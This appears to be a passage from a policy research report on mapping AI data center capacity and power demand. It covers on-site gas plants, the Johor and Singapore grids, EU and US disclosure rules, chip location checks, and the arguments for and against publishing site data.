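Very little of this capacity exists yet. In March 2026, data centers worldwide had 2 GW of on-site gas power in operation and about 7.5 GW under construction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Global Energy Monitor (2026) found that more than half of the gas projects tied to data centers have no named maker for their turbines or engines, and almost a quarter have no start year. Turbines are in short supply, so a project without a supplier may have a long wait.

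Xie and colleagues' forecast suggests that much of the 177 GW is speculative. They count on-site power only when documents show that it will routinely supply a particular site. On that basis, they forecast that it will provide 20% of the electricity for US AI data centers in 2030, or about 35 TWh. If 177 GW of gas plants ran constantly for a year, they could generate about 1,550 TWh, more than 40 times as much. Some of the gap comes from spare turbines and data centers that don't run AI, but most of it probably comes from projects that are late, uncertain or missing from the inventory.

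The documented projects alone include 5.3 GW of behind-the-meter capacity in Texas by 2030, about half of the state's expected growth. That would leave 6.8 GW of the state's 12.1 GW dependent on a public grid. Texas would have 34% of US AI capacity but only about 24% of the AI load on public grids, if on-site power supplies a fifth of capacity nationwide.

A site's demand on the grid can also change after it opens. Many developers intend to use their gas plants only until they get a grid connection, according to BloombergNEF, though they may find it cheaper to keep running them. A campus that switches to the grid adds hundreds of megawatts of demand without any new construction. One that keeps running its gas plant after connecting could add the same demand suddenly if the plant broke down.

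Gas plants are also limited by geography. They need fuel pipelines and air permits, and permits are harder to get in areas that fail federal air quality standards. Better Data Center Project found four gas projects planned within five miles of the Dallas-Fort Worth area that fails the ozone standard, close to a major data center market but outside the zone with the stricter rules.

### A cluster in Johor

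DayOne's two campuses in the Malaysian state of Johor could add about 1,250 MW of demand to the public grid if they take all their power from it.

Singapore, across a narrow strait from Johor, has its own grid and government. It makes data centers compete for grid connections and requires them to serve national strategic objectives, according to BloombergNEF. A map of grid load therefore has to separate Singapore from Johor, though a map of data center markets might reasonably treat them as one cluster, since a signal crosses the strait almost instantly.

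BloombergNEF also reports that in some emerging markets, data centers can connect fairly quickly but the grid relies heavily on coal. Data centers that connect quickly in Malaysia still draw power from a carbon-intensive grid. Xie and colleagues expect emissions from Malaysia's AI data centers to grow 6.4-fold between 2024 and 2030.

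## What must operators disclose, and would more disclosure give better maps?

Governments already hold some of the facts that researchers try to infer from satellite images and permits. Operators in the European Union must report the municipality, owner and power capacity of every sizable data center, but the public sees only national and EU totals. The US government plans a national survey for 2027 and also intends to publish only totals. The EU scheme doesn't count AI chips, and the US government has not yet published its survey questions.

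### The European database

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires data center operators to report their energy use. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details for data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, enough for about 250 GPUs at Stargate Abilene's power per chip. Each data center on a campus needs its own report.

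Operators give the site's name, its owner and operator, its municipality and the month it opened. They also report IT power, floor area, total energy use, energy used by IT equipment and energy from backup generators. They report server and storage capacity, but not the type or number of AI chips.

The scheme doesn't identify users either. A colocation landlord can collect its tenants' figures through an anonymous internal system, so a report can name the landlord without naming the company whose chips fill the building.

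Fast-growing sites will look smaller than they are. Reports are due by May 15 and cover the previous calendar year. If a site's IT power changed during that year, the operator reports a weighted average. For a site that had 50 MW for six months and 150 MW for the next six, the operator reports 100 MW.

Many operators haven't reported. About 770 facilities reported in the first round, roughly 36% of an estimated total of more than 2,000, according to IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The Commission considered only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable, according to *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026). If the bad data was spread evenly across facilities, the database had good information on less than 30% of eligible sites. The Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'*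 describes problems with collecting the data in Ireland, where data centers use an unusually large share of the country's electricity.

The Commission can see every report, and each national government can see those from its own territory. Both must keep the figures for individual sites confidential.

### Public labels from 2027

Some information about individual sites should soon become public. On September 21, 2026, the European Commission proposed a rating scheme for data centers (European Commission, *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026). The European Parliament and the Council then had two months to examine it (The Brussels Times, *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*, 2026).

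Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July draft of the scheme. Each site would get a public label with grades from A to G for PUE and water use, and the first labels would be issued by August 15, 2027. The label would also cover energy sources, flexibility for the grid and readiness to reuse waste heat. Data centers that support defense and civil protection would be exempt.

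None of these indicators gives a site's size, but the PUE grade could slightly improve estimates of it. Suppose permits show that a building has 140 MW of facility power. At Epoch AI's usual peak PUE of 1.4 for companies other than hyperscalers, it has 100 MW of IT power. At 1.15, the limit for an A grade, it has 122 MW. The correction would be rough because the label uses annual PUE, not peak PUE.

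### What a full report would add

The EU database has the most useful fields for a map of any scheme now operating. Suppose a landlord reports a data center with 100 MW of installed IT power. Over a year, its IT equipment used 613,000 MWh and the whole site used 736,000 MWh.

Average IT demand was 613,000 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours, or 70 MW, so the equipment ran at 70% of capacity. The annual PUE was 736,000 ÷ 613,000, or 1.2. A researcher estimating from the cooling equipment might have known only that the site's IT power was probably between 71 and 140 MW. The report removes most of that uncertainty and also gives the owner, the municipality and the opening date.

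A disclosure of a data center's power capacity and municipality is much less useful for estimating its AI compute than for locating the building. A 100 MW building would support about 124,000 H100 equivalents at Stargate Abilene's density, 79,000 at New Carlisle's, and close to zero if it runs email and web hosting. The disclosure also doesn't identify the tenant. It doesn't give an address either, though a researcher could probably find a 100 MW building within one municipality.

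At present, only officials could make this calculation.

### The US surveys

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, started three voluntary pilot studies of data centers in March 2026. It identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state, or the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area, according to a press release from EIA (2026). Each company was to report on at least one data center in its region. The questions covered energy sources, electricity use, site characteristics, server metrics and cooling.

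A company with ten sites could therefore describe just one. The pilots were better suited to testing questions than to mapping a region. EIA told senators it would finish the pilots by September 30 and then develop a mandatory survey, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) found no results or response rate in the sources it consulted in late November.

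On November 27, EIA proposed Form EIA-872, a national survey of data centers with at least 1 MW of IT design capacity. The comment period ends on January 26, and EIA plans to run the survey in 2027. It expects 1,400 responses a year, which is plausible for a survey of every eligible site, since half of the 2,132 US data centers that Guidi and colleagues counted in 2023 and 2024 had at least 4.5 MW.

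The proposal doesn't list the questions or say whether companies must answer. EIA would collect data for each facility but, under a federal confidentiality law, publish only aggregates. The proposal describes these as national statistics, which would help test estimates of total electricity use but wouldn't show which states the demand is in.

A new law could produce more useful regional data. EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) reports that President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026. The law requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its survey of utilities, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). Utilities will have to report electricity sales to data centers separately, according to a fact sheet cited in Edwards's *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*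 (2026).

EIA publishes Form 861 data by utility. If it does the same for electricity sales to data centers, researchers will get a figure for each service area. They will still have to separate AI from cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining, and add any power generated on site. Colossus 2, for example, would look much too small if the figure left out power from its gas turbines.

### Grid registers and state rules

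Federal energy regulators have also approved a plan for utilities in PJM to report customers of 50 MW or more to a large-load register, 商傳媒 reports. NERC has proposed reliability standards for computing loads of at least 50 MW on high-voltage lines. A register like PJM's could cover most big AI campuses, but its purpose is to manage demand, and the grid operator doesn't need to know the chip type for that.

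Texas has gone further for one year, with an audit covering ownership, water and on-site power. Many proposals in other states concern water. Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) lists bills as they stood in mid-March. A Colorado bill would require annual reports, including peak daily water use, starting in June 2028. A California bill would make developers estimate their water use under penalty of perjury before getting a business license.

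| Scheme | Location | Owner | User | AI chips | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Municipality | Yes | No | No | National and EU totals |
| EIA pilots | Selected sites in three regions | Company operating the site | Not a listed topic | Server metrics, details unclear | No results found by late November |
| Form EIA-872, proposed | Individual facility | Questions not yet public | Questions not yet public | Questions not yet public | National statistics |
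| Form 861, after the new law | Utility's service area | No | No | No | Probably sales by utility |

Several bills in the U.S. Congress would require more disclosure. One would make data centers above 100 kW report their location, electricity use and on-site generation, according to congress.wiki, which summarizes legislation. Another, described in congress.wiki's *Data Center Transparency Act*, would have EIA publish reports by state. A third would make operators report to the states where they have data centers. Any bill that doesn't pass by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse.

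### Recording the chips directly

The United States briefly had the basis for a register of large AI clusters. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to make companies report the location and total computing power of any cluster above 10^20 operations per second. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to collect these reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

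The threshold equals about 51,000 H100e in 8-bit operations:

10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500

The threshold is twice as high if it is set in 16-bit operations, so a register has to specify the number format. Core42's 72,000 H100e in New York State would be above the 8-bit threshold but below the 16-bit one. Either threshold would include the five largest US sites and miss the small ones.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that train certain large models. These reports would show who uses the chips, though not necessarily in which building. That rule wasn't final either when Trump revoked the order. The export rule of November 2026 may give the government some of the same information, because suppliers that provide significant compute to Chinese companies now need licenses, but license applications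 are normally confidential.

A third idea is to check the location of the chips themselves. Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip's distance has an upper limit:

Maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

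If a chip replies to a server within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 km from that server. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. Timing replies to several servers in different places can narrow the area.

Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip that is supposed to be in Johor. If the chip has gone to Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, the signal has to travel about 2,000 km each way, which takes at least 20 milliseconds in total. The check would expose the move, unless someone had extracted the chip's key and kept a copy near the server. But it couldn't reliably tell Johor from neighboring Singapore.

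The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips that leave the United States, in order to catch smuggling. It would not cover chips in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute probably is, and it doesn't provide for a public map of compute elsewhere.

### Nondisclosure agreements and shell companies

Local officials often know who is behind a data center long before the public does. A developer may ask them to sign a nondisclosure agreement before it names the client or discusses power and water. The developer may also buy land and apply for permits through a company with an unfamiliar name, such as Westwood Solutions for Google's site in Omaha.

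In 2025, Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby of the University of Mary Washington reported that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities they examined (81%) had signed these agreements. Officials there may face such requests unusually often, so the percentage can't be applied to the whole country.

This secrecy mostly affects what a map shows about ownership and timing. A shell company can't hide a 100 MW building, but it can keep a planned site out of its parent company's total until someone links the two. The No Harm Data Center Act, a House bill that was still a proposal in mid-2026, would ban nondisclosure agreements with municipalities, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

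### The case against disclosure

Companies object mainly on commercial grounds. A rival could use a site's power and opening date to estimate its costs or how much computing it can sell. Chip counts would be even more sensitive because they could show what a company is buying and how large a model it could train.

This argument shaped the European rules. In its December 2023 draft, the Commission already proposed publishing the data in aggregated form. In early 2024, Microsoft and the industry group DigitalEurope proposed the same article, which would make all data on individual sites confidential. Schmidt and Joyner found that the final text adopted this article almost word for word, so the figures also can't be obtained through freedom of information requests.

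According to sources, the Commission internally believes that operators might stop reporting if their figures became public. Only 36% reported even with a promise of confidentiality, so secrecy is not enough to make companies comply, but publication might have lowered that figure further.

DIGITALEUROPE's *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) also calls performance standards premature and warns that they could distort the market, partly because water use, energy efficiency and heat reuse affect one another. That is a better argument against grading sites than against publishing their power capacity.

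Operators can also object to the cost of disclosure. EIA halted a 2024 survey of cryptocurrency mines after two mining companies sued, calling it rushed and invasive, according to Kearney. EIA estimates that its new survey will cost $1.16 million a year in total, or about $830 and nine hours per response. That should be small compared with the cost of the facilities it covers, since Epoch AI assumes that one megawatt of AI data center costs around $38 million. A count of chips by model would take more work, but owners presumably track equipment this expensive already.

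The security objection is that a precise list would help saboteurs and hostile states choose targets. Data Center Map already hides some coordinates in the Middle East for this reason. The objection is weak for the locations of giant campuses that anyone can see in satellite images. It is stronger for floor plans, backup power, military users, and small sites that look like ordinary buildings. A complete government register would also attract hackers, even if officials never published it.

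### The case for disclosure

Grid planning is the most common argument for more reporting. *Information is Power* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues for federal reporting, citing rising demand and an unstable grid. Senators Warren and Hawley have asked for mandatory annual reports on the same grounds, in a letter published by Warren's office (2026).

Planners also need to know what happens after a project is announced. The US Energy Department told federal regulators that tracking whether projects open, shrink or are canceled would help assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Researchers could also use such a record to calculate what share of projects are completed, which they can't learn from connection queues.

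Another argument for disclosure is that people can't consent to a project they know nothing about. The Aarhus Convention, an international treaty, gives the public access to environmental information. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the EU's confidentiality clause could violate EU transparency rules. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam said officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to remove the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

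An analyst needs to know about each site's grid connection and backup power to judge how much compute a blackout could take offline. Judging who could train a dangerous model requires knowing which chips each site has and who uses them. Energy reports help with the first question but hardly at all with the second.

### Confidential reports, public regional totals

A regulator could collect full details in confidence and publish totals by state or grid region. This would protect most trade secrets and still improve public maps, because researchers could calculate their coverage of each region. They now have only a rough worldwide estimate. If the regulator reported 2,000 MW of AI capacity in Ohio and researchers had found sites with 1,200 MW, they would know that their coverage there was 60% and that the other 800 MW was also in Ohio.

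National totals would resolve much of the disagreement about country shares, even if no new site appeared on a map. But they would need a clear definition of AI compute and a stated number format, which China's official total lacks.

Regional totals are hardest to publish where one company has nearly all the AI capacity, because the total reveals that company's capacity. Statistical agencies usually withhold such figures or merge them with a neighboring area's. For the Tennessee Valley Authority, where Colossus 2 has 1,246 MW, either approach would hide one of the most important numbers on the map. The regulator could instead publish the figure after a delay or ask the company for permission, since outside estimates of the site's size are already public.

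Confidential data also needs checking, because outsiders can't spot the mistakes. One way is to compare it with utility sales. If data centers in a region report buying 6 TWh from the grid and utilities report selling them 8 TWh, a quarter of the electricity is missing from the data centers' reports because some sites didn't report or reported too little.
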